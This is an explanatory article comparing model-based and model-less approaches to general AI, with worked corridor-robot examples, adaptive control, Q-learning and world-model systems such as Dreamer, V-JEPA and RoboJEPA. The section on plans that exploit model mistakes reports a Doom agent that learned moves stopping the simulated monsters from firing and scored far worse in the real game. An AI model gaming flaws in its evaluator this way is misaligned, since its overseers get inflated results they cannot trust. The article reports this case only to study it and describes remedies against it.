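# Model-based and model-less routes to artificial general intelligence, and whether either can be made safe

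## What model-based and model-less mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do most of the intellectual work people do, including work it wasn't prepared for. Some researchers think such a machine must have a model of the world, a component that predicts the results of its possible actions, and must use those predictions to plan. Others think a system built without such a component can reach general intelligence by adjusting its behaviour in response to feedback. The choice also matters for safety. Engineers can, at least in principle, inspect a model-based system's predictions before it acts on them, but there is no obvious equivalent for a model-less system.

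### A robot in a corridor

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In a small example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with a stairwell at cell 0 and a dock at cell 4. The robot starts at cell 3 and must reach the dock. Each time it tries to move toward the dock, it advances one cell with probability 0.9 and slips back one cell with probability 0.1. A trip ends at the dock or in the stairwell.

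The robot is the agent, which chooses what to do, and everything it acts on is the environment. The state is whatever about the environment matters for what happens next, which here is the cell number. An action is a choice available to the agent, such as a move toward the dock. The transition function, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the true probability of each next state s′ for each state s and action a. For a move toward the dock from cell 3, it assigns 0.9 to cell 4 and 0.1 to cell 2. The reward is a number that scores what happened, such as 1 for a trip that ends at the dock and 0 for one that ends in the stairwell. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on its observations and its goal, if it has one. For example, "Move toward the dock from every cell" is a complete policy for this corridor.

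In practice, agents seldom observe the full state. A single camera frame, for example, may leave out something the agent needs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines a policy over the whole history of observations and actions.

Researchers have tried to define "general" in the same terms. Zhu's generalist agent is a single policy that earns high expected reward on average across many environments and tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives a goal, which may be a chain of sub-goals up to some fixed length. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible policy's, where δ is a permitted failure rate. Neither standard defines AGI, because both leave open how wide the range of tasks has to be. For example, a robot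 that could run any sequence of errands in one small building might meet the second standard.

### One test for two designs

A single question separates the designs: before it acts, does the agent consult predictions of what its actions would cause?

A model-based agent has a world model, which predicts the state that follows a given action in a given state, and a planner, which uses that model to search over possible actions. In the corridor, the world model could be a table of transition probabilities that the robot estimated from earlier trips or an engineer entered by hand. The planner reads from the table that a move toward the dock from cell 3 succeeds nine times in ten, and compares this with the likely results of the other actions.

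A model-less agent maps its observations to actions and uses feedback to adjust the mapping. Reinforcement learning researchers call this model-free. A model-less robot might store one number for each pairing of cell and action, and raise or lower some of those numbers after each finished trip. At cell 3, it takes the action with the highest number for that cell, but it can't work out from the numbers which cell comes next.

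The number is still a kind of prediction, so the test has to specify what is predicted. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, describe Q-learning, the standard method of this type. Q(x, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state x and behaves optimally from then on. It doesn't predict which states the agent will pass through. Sutton and colleagues count Q-learning as working without a model because it never estimates the transition probabilities. To pass the test, then, a system must predict states, not just reward. The difference matters when the task changes. If the robot's new destination is cell 1, its table of transitions is as accurate as before, but its Q values all refer to the old destination.

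### Craik and Brooks

The case for models is older than AI research. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thought works by modelling. A person translates an outside event into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those to further symbols, and translates the result back, as when a builder puts up a bridge from a design. Machines already did something similar. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of several frequencies into one that follows the water level. Craik considered it a model because it has a similar "relation-structure" to the tide, meaning that it works in the same way as the thing it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time.

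A model is useful because it is cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing. The designers of the *Queen Mary*, for example, tested a model in a tank. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could likewise test alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arose, and Craik expected it to behave more safely as a result. The model has to include the organism's own actions because a planner needs forecasts that depend on what the agent does. The tide predictor has no such requirement, since it forecasts an event that nobody can change.

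Craik offered this as a hypothesis. He acknowledged that a mind might also work in other ways, that the physiological evidence was scant, and that any working model must break down somewhere because it differs from what it imitates.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view half a century later. Much AI of the period planned its actions from a central description of its surroundings. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots built instead from activity producers that run in parallel. Each has its own perception and action, they communicate little with one another, and there is no central part. The robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Richens and colleagues sum up his thesis as the claim that the world is its own best model. A robot that can keep sensing its surroundings has less need to store a description of them.

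Brooks opposed what he described as the orthodox view, that a machine needs an objective model of the world in which it identifies each separate object and tracks it over time. This is a narrower position than rejecting representation altogether, which critics often took him to do. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes him on both the orthodoxy and the criticism.

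Neither Craik's nor Brooks's evidence extends to general intelligence. Craik gave reasons to think that modelling works, but not that it is the only approach that does. Brooks's robots showed that a machine can move around an office without a central model, but most human work requires much more than that. Richens and colleagues grant that model-less systems that handle a wide range of tasks have since largely supported Brooks's view, though they suspect that such systems acquire models that nobody built into them.

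### The same division in control engineering

Control engineers make the same distinction between indirect and direct adaptive control. An adaptive controller retunes itself while it runs, because its designers do not know the exact properties of the plant (the aircraft, furnace or engine under control) or because those properties drift. An indirect controller estimates a model of the plant and computes its control rule from that model. A direct controller adjusts the rule from its errors, without estimating the plant. According to *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (2025), engineers first introduced the direct kind for aircraft, while the indirect kind emerged in digital process control.

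As *The Rationale for Second Level Adaptation* (2015) explains, a direct controller learns from the control error, the gap between what the plant did and what it should have done. An indirect controller learns from the identification error, the gap between what the plant did and what the estimated model predicted.

Sutton and colleagues applied these terms to reinforcement learning. Q-learning is direct. One indirect method is to estimate the transition probabilities and then run dynamic programming, a family of methods for computing the best action in every state from a known model. They argued for the direct route on the grounds that it can save computation. Deriving a control rule from a model takes little computation for simple linear problems, so the choice makes little practical difference there. For nonlinear optimal control, the derivation takes much more, and the controller has to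 repeat it at every step.

Many of the aircraft systems were "model reference" controllers. Their reference model describes how the plant should respond and does not predict how it will, so a direct controller of this type is model-less despite its name. A model-less controller can also be designed using a model. Landau, Lozano and colleagues note in their textbook *Adaptive Control* (2011) that, for certain plants and control strategies, an engineer can rewrite the plant model so that adaptation acts on the controller's own settings. This makes the scheme direct, and the running controller does not estimate a model.

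### Four machines

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and turns on the heater when the room is too cold. It forecasts nothing, so by this test it is model-less. It is a very limited example of a model-less agent, though, because its rule never changes in response to feedback. A thermostat that learned to switch off earlier after overshooting would be a better example.

James Watt's steam governor has two weighted arms on a shaft that the engine spins. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage narrows the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. The angle of the arms tracks the engine's speed, so the governor arguably represents the current state. But nothing in the linkage corresponds to the speed the engine would reach if the valve closed a little further. Richens and colleagues insist on the same distinction. They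 define a world model as an approximation of the transition function, so a representation of the present state alone does not qualify.

A conventional chess engine is at the other extreme. It works out the position that each legal move would produce, then the positions after each reply, and so on for many moves, and it picks the line with the best outcome against good play. Its world model is the rules of chess, which a programmer wrote in without error. But the search has to stop somewhere, and the scores the engine gives to the positions where it stops may be tuned using feedback from the results of past games.

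A language-model agent is much harder to classify. It is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by repeatedly issuing commands and reading the results as text. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of which describes actions and their results. They then fine-tune it and apply reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The first stage looks like learning a model and the second looks like the model-less approach, but both change the same network.

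Zhu explains how one network can serve as both a policy and a world model. An interaction can be written as a sequence that starts with the task and then alternates between observations and actions. The network is trained with the same objective throughout, which is to predict the next item. It acts as a policy when that item is an action and as a world model when it is an observation.

Whether the agent consults such predictions before it acts can vary from one step to the next. An agent that issues a command straight away is behaving as a model-less agent. If it first writes that deleting a certain folder would break the program, and this sentence changes the command it then issues, it has consulted a prediction written in prose. Some developers give the agent a separate simulator of web pages to plan with, as in a system called WebDreamer, and such an agent is plainly model-based. The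 classification therefore depends on the assembled system and how it runs, not on the language model alone. A fluent forecast can still be poor, and Zhu warns that ordinary text training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or long chains of events.

### What researchers call a world model

The phrase "world model" also causes confusion. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the field has no universally accepted definition of it. In model-based reinforcement learning, the phrase refers fairly precisely to a learned transition model together with a reward predictor. People now also use it for video generators that do not model actions, for language models, and for simulators in medicine and climate science.

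Definitions of a world model differ over what it produces. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, contrasts the chip company NVIDIA, whose definition centres on generating video, with Hafner and colleagues, whose models predict the consequences of actions in a compressed internal representation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, discusses the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's classification of world models into renderers that generate pixels, simulators that predict state transitions and planners that propose actions. The team objects that one internal model could produce all of these outputs, and prefers to define a world model as a compressed account of how the physical world changes state, built with limited computing resources. Li's classification counts planners as world models,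 whereas in the older usage a planner is a separate component that uses one.

Other definitions leave out either prediction or the agent. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asks for "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities. Taken literally, this definition would include an accurate floor plan marked with the robot's position, which predicts nothing, though Marcus adds that he has something close to a physics engine in mind. The paper also describes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a world model in a system that does not act. The system would assess the likely effects of actions that other AI systems recommend.

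Planning requires predictions that depend on the action. Suppose a video model learns from recordings of the corridor robot, which nearly always heads for the dock. When shown the robot at cell 3, the model will predict the robot at cell 4. That prediction fits the recordings, but it doesn't help the robot decide whether to turn round, because it is the same whichever way the robot intends to go. As Zhu puts it, such predictors average over whatever behaviour the data contain.

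### Built in, present, or used for planning

People who ask whether an AI system "has a world model" may be asking any of these questions:

- Did its designers build a world model in?
- Does the trained system contain one, wherever it came from?
- Does the system use one to plan?

For a chess engine the answer to each question is yes, and for Watt's governor it is no, which may be why the questions are so easy to confuse. In newer systems the answers can differ. Fast-WAM, a robot-control system that Zhu describes, learns to predict video and actions jointly, but at run time it can produce actions without predicting any future frames, and it performs competitively with systems that do generate them. Its designers built prediction into the training, but the robot acts without planning. Dyna, an architecture that Sutton proposed in 1990, learns a model from real experience, uses the model to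 generate imaginary experience, and applies the same reinforcement learning to both. An agent trained this way could likewise act from its learned values alone, without consulting any prediction when it chooses, even though a model had shaped its habits.

In the reverse case, an agent has an implicit world model, which is predictive knowledge of the environment that researchers can recover from the agent although nobody built a part to hold it. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines an approximate transition function. Their theorem shows only that the model is present, and it would apply equally to an agent that never plans.

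A system may therefore have a model even if nobody built one in, and a network that contains predictive knowledge may not use it to plan. The second point matters more to a safety engineer, because checking an agent's forecasts gives little protection if the agent does not use them to choose its actions.

### Proofs and estimates

A safety proof derives from stated assumptions that a system meets its specification, which is a formal statement of which outcomes count as safe. For the corridor, the specification might be that a trip does not end in the stairwell. If the robot always heads for the dock and every move slips with probability exactly 0.1, whatever happened before, the chance of a fall can be found by solving three linked equations, one each for cells 1, 2 and 3. For a trip starting in cell 3, it is exactly 1 in 820, so the robot provably meets a specification that tolerates one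 fall in 500 trips. If a wet floor raises the chance of a slip to 0.2, the chance of a fall becomes 1 in 85. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to this corridor because its assumption about slips is false.

A risk estimate is a probability, with some uncertainty, based on evidence about the machine itself, such as trial runs, incident records or expert judgement. An observer who counts 12 falls in 10,000 trips has an estimate close to the calculated figure without knowing anything about slips. If trips are independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6 to 21 falls in 10,000. The observer also has to assume that future trips will resemble the recorded ones. Assumptions like this are easier to overlook than those behind a calculation, because the observer can get the number without writing them down.

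Some properties of model-less agents can be proved too. Sutton and colleagues cite a proof by Christopher Watkins, who devised Q-learning, that its estimates converge to the correct values with probability one if the step sizes are suitable and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof concerns the long run and does not limit what the agent does while it learns. To meet the second condition, the robot in the corridor would have to keep trying moves that lead toward the stairwell.

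## How a model-based agent works and where it fails

A model-based agent repeatedly collects experience, fits its world model to that experience, searches inside the model for a good sequence of actions, takes the first one and records the result. Small errors in the model often grow over a long plan, and the search often selects plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

### The loop in the corridor

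Suppose the corridor robot has two gears, standard and low, and no information about how often each slips. The true slip probabilities are 0.1 in standard gear, as before, and 0.2 in low gear.

The robot first drives around and records the state s, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r for each move. Suppose it makes 200 moves in standard gear, of which 22 slip, and 50 in low gear, of which 11 slip.

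It then fits a model, p_θ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. A standard training loss, averaged over N recorded moves, is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(s′, r | s, a)

The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to what happened. If slips are equally likely in every cell, θ consists of two slip probabilities, and the values that minimise the loss are the observed fractions, 22/200 = 0.11 and 11/50 = 0.22, so fitting this model just means counting. Counting doesn't work for camera images because a robot hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice, so designers use a neural network and gradually adjust its weights to reduce the loss. If the network outputs a single predicted state instead of probabilities, the loss is usually the distance between that prediction and the state that followed.

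To plan H moves ahead, the robot looks for the actions a₁, …, a_H that maximise

E_θ[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

which is the total reward, averaged over the futures that the model predicts. With H = 3, a robot at cell 3 can reach the dock in two ways. It can advance at once, or it can slip to cell 2 and then advance twice. In standard gear the model puts the chance of arrival at 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.977. In low gear the figure is 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.78 × 0.78, or about 0.914. The six sequences that mix the gears fall in between, so the planner picks standard gear throughout.

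The robot makes only the first of these moves, checks which cell it is in, adds the outcome to its counts and plans again. Control engineers call replanning after each move "model predictive control", and Zhu notes that they also use it when they already know the system's dynamics.

Three moves with two gears give only 8 possible sequences, but 20 moves give more than a million, so planners for larger problems sample sequences instead of comparing them all. Several of the robots below use the cross-entropy method. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences and runs each one through the model. It then keeps the best few, draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them, and repeats.

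### How much of the future to predict

Some world models are full simulators that predict everything a camera would see. *Atlas* (2026), from World Labs, the company Fei-Fei Li founded, generates up to a minute of high-resolution video that the company says stays consistent in three dimensions. People can judge a simulator's predictions by watching them. But simulators need a lot of computation, much of it for details that don't affect the plan, such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

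The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, predict a compressed state. An encoder shrinks each video frame to a much smaller set of numbers, and a dynamics model predicts the next set from the current one and the action. During training, a decoder also has to rebuild the frame from those numbers, so the numbers have to retain most of what was visible.

Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020). Its model keeps less information because it isn't trained to reconstruct the board or screen. The network starts from an internal state, applies a sequence of actions, and learns to predict the reward, the eventual outcome and the move that a search would choose. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which searched using the games' true rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a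 new record across 57 Atari games. But its internal states only have to preserve what affects the reward. If designers trained the corridor robot this way on trips to the dock, its model might leave out a charging point halfway along, and would be little help if the robot later had to go there.

The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts abstract representations. One network encodes the present scene, another predicts the encoding of the next scene, and the loss compares the predicted encoding with the actual one. Because the model does not have to reconstruct pixels, the encoder can discard unpredictable details. However, the encoder could also give every scene the same encoding, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. To prevent this, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) takes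 its targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder and blocks training from adjusting those targets to fit the predictions.

Abstract predictions are harder to inspect. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) had to train a separate decoder to turn their model's predictions into video. The decoder also generates the three frames between each predicted frame and the next, so an engineer watching the video sees some motion that the world model never predicted.

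Existing JEPA world models can also miss rare accidents. *VJEPA* (2026), which proposes a probabilistic version of the architecture, points out that these models are deterministic, meaning that they predict one future instead of a spread of possible ones. In the corridor, a model that must make a single prediction, and is penalized by its absolute distance from the truth, does best by always predicting an advance, so its forecasts would leave out the one move in ten that slips.

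### Practice inside the model

Like Dyna, Dreamer agents practise on experience that their world model generates, which their developers call training in imagination.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3 and tested it on the video game Minecraft. Every game starts in a randomly generated world, and experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The researchers used default settings and no human recordings. Every DreamerV3 agent they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. Several strong competing algorithms got as far as making an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. The researchers also removed different learning signals in turn and concluded that the agent relied mainly on the signal from reconstructing what it saw, and less on reward.

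Its successor, Dreamer 4, did not play the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a world model on recorded video, some of it labelled with the players' actions. They then taught the network to imitate recorded actions and predict rewards, and finally improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the frozen model. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it after learning purely from recordings. It used one hundredth as much data as VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent. This first success does not show that Dreamer 4 can obtain diamonds reliably.

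When a Dreamer agent plays, its policy uses the world model's internal features but doesn't search through possible futures, so the trained agent chooses actions much as a model-less one does.

### Planning on real robots

V-JEPA 2 plans before each action. Assran and colleagues at Meta trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the encoding of what was missing. Because these predictions took no account of actions, the researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network on under 62 hours of robot-arm video, paired with the arm's recorded movements. The second network's loss adds its error in predicting one step ahead to its error after two steps, where it uses its own first prediction as input for the second.

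The robot has no reward. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the planner looks for the movements that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_H; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where z is the encoding of the current camera image, s is the arm's position, P is the predicted encoding after H movements and z_goal is the encoding of the photograph. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences.

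Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten trials per task in each. It completed pick-and-place in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box. Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations and has no world model, completed 15% and 10%. The researchers also compared V-JEPA 2 with a version of Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, that they had adapted for planning. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed pick-and-place. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action, even though it evaluated ten times as many samples per round.

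This is good evidence that planning takes less computation when a system predicts encodings rather than video. It is weaker evidence of long-range planning, because people did much of that planning themselves. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the system switched between them on a fixed schedule. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned only one action ahead.

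RoboJEPA, which Zholus and colleagues released in October 2026, removes the intermediate photographs. Its encoder is a later version of the V-JEPA 2 encoder, and the researchers trained its predictor on about 15,000 hours of video from 23 datasets and 12 types of robot. The largest version of the predictor has 8 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for V-JEPA 2's predictor. The table compares RoboJEPA's success rates on a real arm with those of two vision-language-action models, which extend language-model methods to camera images and robot commands.

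| Task | RoboJEPA, 8 billion | RoboJEPA, 4 billion | π0.5 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 67% | 60% | 5% | 22% |
| Lift an object | 50% | 30% | 0% | 12% |
| Pick and place | 27% | 21% | 53% | 40% |

Zholus and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison. The two vision-language-action models followed text instructions instead of a photograph, and had extra training on data from this type of robot that included few examples of lifting on its own. Still, the planner did worst on the task that needed the longest plan, and the two vision-language-action models did best on it.

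The main result of *RoboJEPA* concerns scale. The prediction error on unfamiliar scenes follows

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the computation spent on training, A, α and γ are fitted constants, and E is the error that remains however large C becomes. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the error of the larger ones. It also implied that the 8-billion-parameter model is already close to E, so a bigger model trained on the same data would gain little.

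Representing the scene as separate objects may help more. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) bases its predictions on such objects and reports 86.1% planning success on a set of robot-arm tasks, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Its developers also created the benchmark, so the margin needs independent confirmation.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that companies won't reach human-level intelligence by enlarging language models. In his view, text is an unusually easy kind of data. Words are discrete symbols, while the output of cameras and other sensors is messier and harder to predict. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He wants systems that can anticipate the results of their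 own actions and plan accordingly, at several timescales. (He also says, according to VentureBeat, that such systems can do nothing except accomplish the goals they are given, which is a separate claim about safety.)

He also claims, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. Children born blind receive none of that visual data and still grow up to be generally intelligent, which weakens the comparison. But they do act on the world and feel the results, so their example doesn't weaken the rest of his case.

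The strength of LeCun's claim isn't entirely clear. Observer reports that in June 2026 he said better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". Dina reports that in July he held that they would not get there.

People who scale language models reply that predicting text well enough requires a model of whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. To predict the next line of an engineer's report on a bridge collapse, it helps to know what loads a bridge can bear. LeCun has underestimated such systems before. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this from text. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

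The same methods also extend beyond text. π0.5 scored 53% on pick-and-place, so it is hard to call the model completely helpless in the physical world, though its 0% on lifting suggests that its competence is uneven. The weak point in Sutskever's argument is that a network might predict most text from shallower regularities, and a low prediction error doesn't show whether it has learned those or something deeper.

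LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Observer calls this the largest seed round in European history.

The company has shown little so far. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted at the time that it had no product and no research results of its own. LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA the previous December. The 1.6-billion-parameter model interprets images about as well as the best 2-billion-parameter models, with roughly a third of the decoding operations, but it doesn't plan. In September 2026 an AMI vice-president still described the company as in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies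 are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The robot results that best support LeCun's design come from his former employer.

### Errors that compound

To look H steps ahead, a model has to take its own predictions as input. Suppose that each prediction is off by at most ε, and that each step of the real dynamics stretches an existing gap between two states by a factor of at most L. After H steps, the gap between forecast and reality is at most

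ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

If L is 1, a 50-step forecast can be off by 50ε. If L is 1.1, the error can reach about 1,164ε, and if L is 0.9, it never exceeds 10ε. A model can therefore be good enough for long plans in a system that settles down, such as a room cooling to the temperature outside, and useless in one that magnifies small differences, such as a wobbling tower of blocks. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that ε holds for states the model itself has produced, which may look unlike anything in its training data.

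Assran and colleagues identify this accumulation of error as a limitation of V-JEPA 2. Zholus and colleagues measured how it affects planning. In a simulated kitchen, they placed a large appliance between a robot's gripper and its target, so that moving straight toward the target would fail. They first tested models trained on rollouts of only two steps. As training computation increased, their prediction error fell smoothly, but their success at getting round the appliance did not improve correspondingly. A model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion.

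The researchers then repeated the last phase of training with ten-step rollouts. Larger models now did consistently better. Performance began to rise sharply at around 10²¹ training operations and levelled off at around 10²², while models below 300 million parameters still tended to get stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. The new training also used sharper images, so the longer rollouts may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, the first result shows that average prediction error can be a misleading way to judge a world model, because it can keep falling while plans get no better.

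Long practice rollouts are one remedy, but they take a lot of compute, so Zholus and colleagues used them only in the final phase. Another is to prepare the model for flawed input. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the frames it has already generated, so that small imperfections affect the next prediction less. Frequent replanning also helps, because each new observation corrects the forecast's starting point.

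The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner and colleagues started imaginary sequences from real, recorded states and ran them for only a few steps, which helped their agent learn quickly. But a short plan can miss important outcomes that lie beyond its last step. From cell 1 of the corridor, no two-move plan reaches the dock, so every sequence has a predicted reward of zero, including those that head for the stairwell. Designers usually fix this by adding an estimate of the reward expected after the plan ends. That estimate is the kind of number a model-less agent learns, and it has errors of its own.

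### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

Compounding errors would be a problem even if the agent chose plans at random. A planner makes the problem worse by choosing the plan with the highest predicted reward, which may rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it.

Suppose the corridor robot had tried low gear only five times and had not slipped. With a true slip probability of 0.2, this happens about one time in three. The robot would estimate a slip rate of zero, so its planner would predict certain arrival and pick low gear every time. The real chance of a fall on a trip from cell 3 would rise about tenfold, to 1 in 85, as it did on the wet floor. This kind of error is more likely when the robot has more options. If it had ten gears as slippery as this one and tried each five times, there would be a 98% chance that at least one never slipped in its trials.

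In the corridor, the robot corrects this mistake because it soon slips in low gear and updates its count. An agent that learns only from recordings can't make such a correction before people use it. The opposite mistake can last even when the robot keeps learning, because if a good gear happens to slip on its first two tries, the planner may never choose it again.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber measured the effect in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), to which Fortune traces many of today's world-model projects. Their agent learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom by practising entirely inside a learned model. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. With the model's randomness set low, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. It averaged 2,086 inside the model but 193 in the real game, slightly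 worse than the 210 that random movement achieved.

Ha and Schmidhuber increased the model's randomness so that its flaws were harder for the agent to exploit. At the best setting, the agent scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the actual game. Increasing the randomness further lowered the score in the game.

Another remedy is to train an ensemble, a group of models that differ in their random starting weights and often in their training samples. The models tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so a planner can average their predictions or penalize plans on which they disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials* (Chua et al., 2018) used such an ensemble for planning and matched a leading model-less method on a simulated running task with an eighth of the experience. Simple statistics could give the corridor robot similar protection. Five moves without a slip are compatible,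 at the usual 95% level, with a slip rate as high as 45%, so a cautious planner would stay in standard gear.

As a related safeguard, Dreamer 4's training penalises the policy for moving far from the behaviour in the recordings, which keeps it closer to situations the model has data about. But this penalty, like one for disagreement, also discourages unfamiliar actions that would be better, so designers have to decide how much improvement to give up.

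A more serious weakness of ensembles is that their members learn from the same experience, so they can all make the same mistake. If every recorded trip took place on a dry floor and the robot has no way to detect water, each model will predict a slip rate of about 0.1 on a wet floor, and their agreement will give the planner no reason for caution.

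## How a model-less agent works and where it fails

A model-less agent has no faulty forecasts for a planner to exploit. But it usually needs more experience than a model-based agent, and much of what it learns applies only to the goal it was trained on.

### Control without an estimate

Direct adaptive control provides the simplest example. Let x be a machine's deviation from its target position, and suppose that

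x′ = ax + u

where x′ is the rate at which x changes, u is the controller's push, and a is a constant that the engineer doesn't know. If a is positive, any deviation grows by itself. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, u = −kx, which gives x′ = (a − k)x. The deviation therefore shrinks once the gain k is larger than a. Since the controller doesn't know a, it keeps raising the gain for as long as any deviation remains:

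k′ = gx²

Here g is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation.

Suppose a and g are both 1, and the machine starts at x = 1 with no gain. The deviation grows until the gain k passes 1, peaking at about 1.41, and then shrinks toward zero while the gain levels off at about 2.41. If the machine starts at x = 3 instead, the gain levels off at about 4.16, although a is the same. The final gain is large enough to shrink the deviation toward zero, but it depends on where the machine starts, so it is not an estimate of a.

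An indirect controller estimates a first. Because x′ − u = ax, a single exact reading of x′ = 1 when x = 1 and u = 0 shows that a is 1. With noisy readings, the controller can use the least-squares estimate

â = Σ x(x′ − u) / Σ x²

It then sets u = −(â + 1)x, which makes x′ equal to −x if the estimate is right. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence, because the controller treats its estimate as the true value. If an operator later wants the deviation to shrink three times as fast, the controller replaces the 1 with a 3. The direct controller can't make this calculation because it has no estimate of a.

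A direct controller, however, can manage with less information. To estimate a system accurately, a controller usually has to disturb it in varied ways, which conflicts with keeping it steady. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, point out that many adaptive controllers can follow a target without such disturbances, because they learn only what the task requires. In one of their simulations, a direct controller made a system follow a moving signal. Halfway through, the researchers cut the damping, a measure of friction, to a hundredth of its original value. The controller quickly changed its settings and kept the system following the signal.

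A weakness of the rule k′ = gx² is that the gain can never fall, because x² is never negative. In a real machine, small disturbances would keep pushing it up. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) warns that high gains from aggressive learning can require more than the actuators can deliver, and can excite movements that the designers left out of their equations. The standard proof that x settles at zero assumes no such disturbances or movements.

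### Q-learning in the corridor

The controller above has a fixed target. Sutton and colleagues were interested in tasks where finding the right target is much of the problem. An engineer can't easily specify the path of each limb of a two-legged robot, but can give it the objective of moving forward, keeping its balance and avoiding damage to itself. Meeting such an objective as well as possible is called optimal control, and almost all adaptive methods for it at the time were indirect.

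Their main example of a direct method was Q-learning. After an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The step size β sets how much the stored number changes, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The term max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest number stored for any action in the new state.

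Suppose the corridor robot is at cell 2, where its number for moving toward the dock is 0.50. It moves to cell 3, where its highest number is 0.80, and receives no reward. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the new evidence is 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the stored number rises halfway toward 0.72, from 0.50 to 0.61. If the robot later tries the same move but slips to cell 1, where its highest number is 0.40, the new evidence is 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36, and the stored number falls halfway toward 0.36, from 0.61 to 0.485.

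If the robot keeps trying both directions and gradually reduces β, its numbers for moving toward the dock approach about 0.69, 0.85 and 0.98 at cells 1, 2 and 3. These numbers fully reflect the effect of slips, although the robot never records how often it slips.

The method can be slow because each update carries information back by only one move. If all the numbers start at zero, the first trip that reaches the dock changes only the number for the final move from cell 3. The robot has to pass through cell 2 again before cell 2's number improves. A robot with a world model could work out the consequences for every cell at once.

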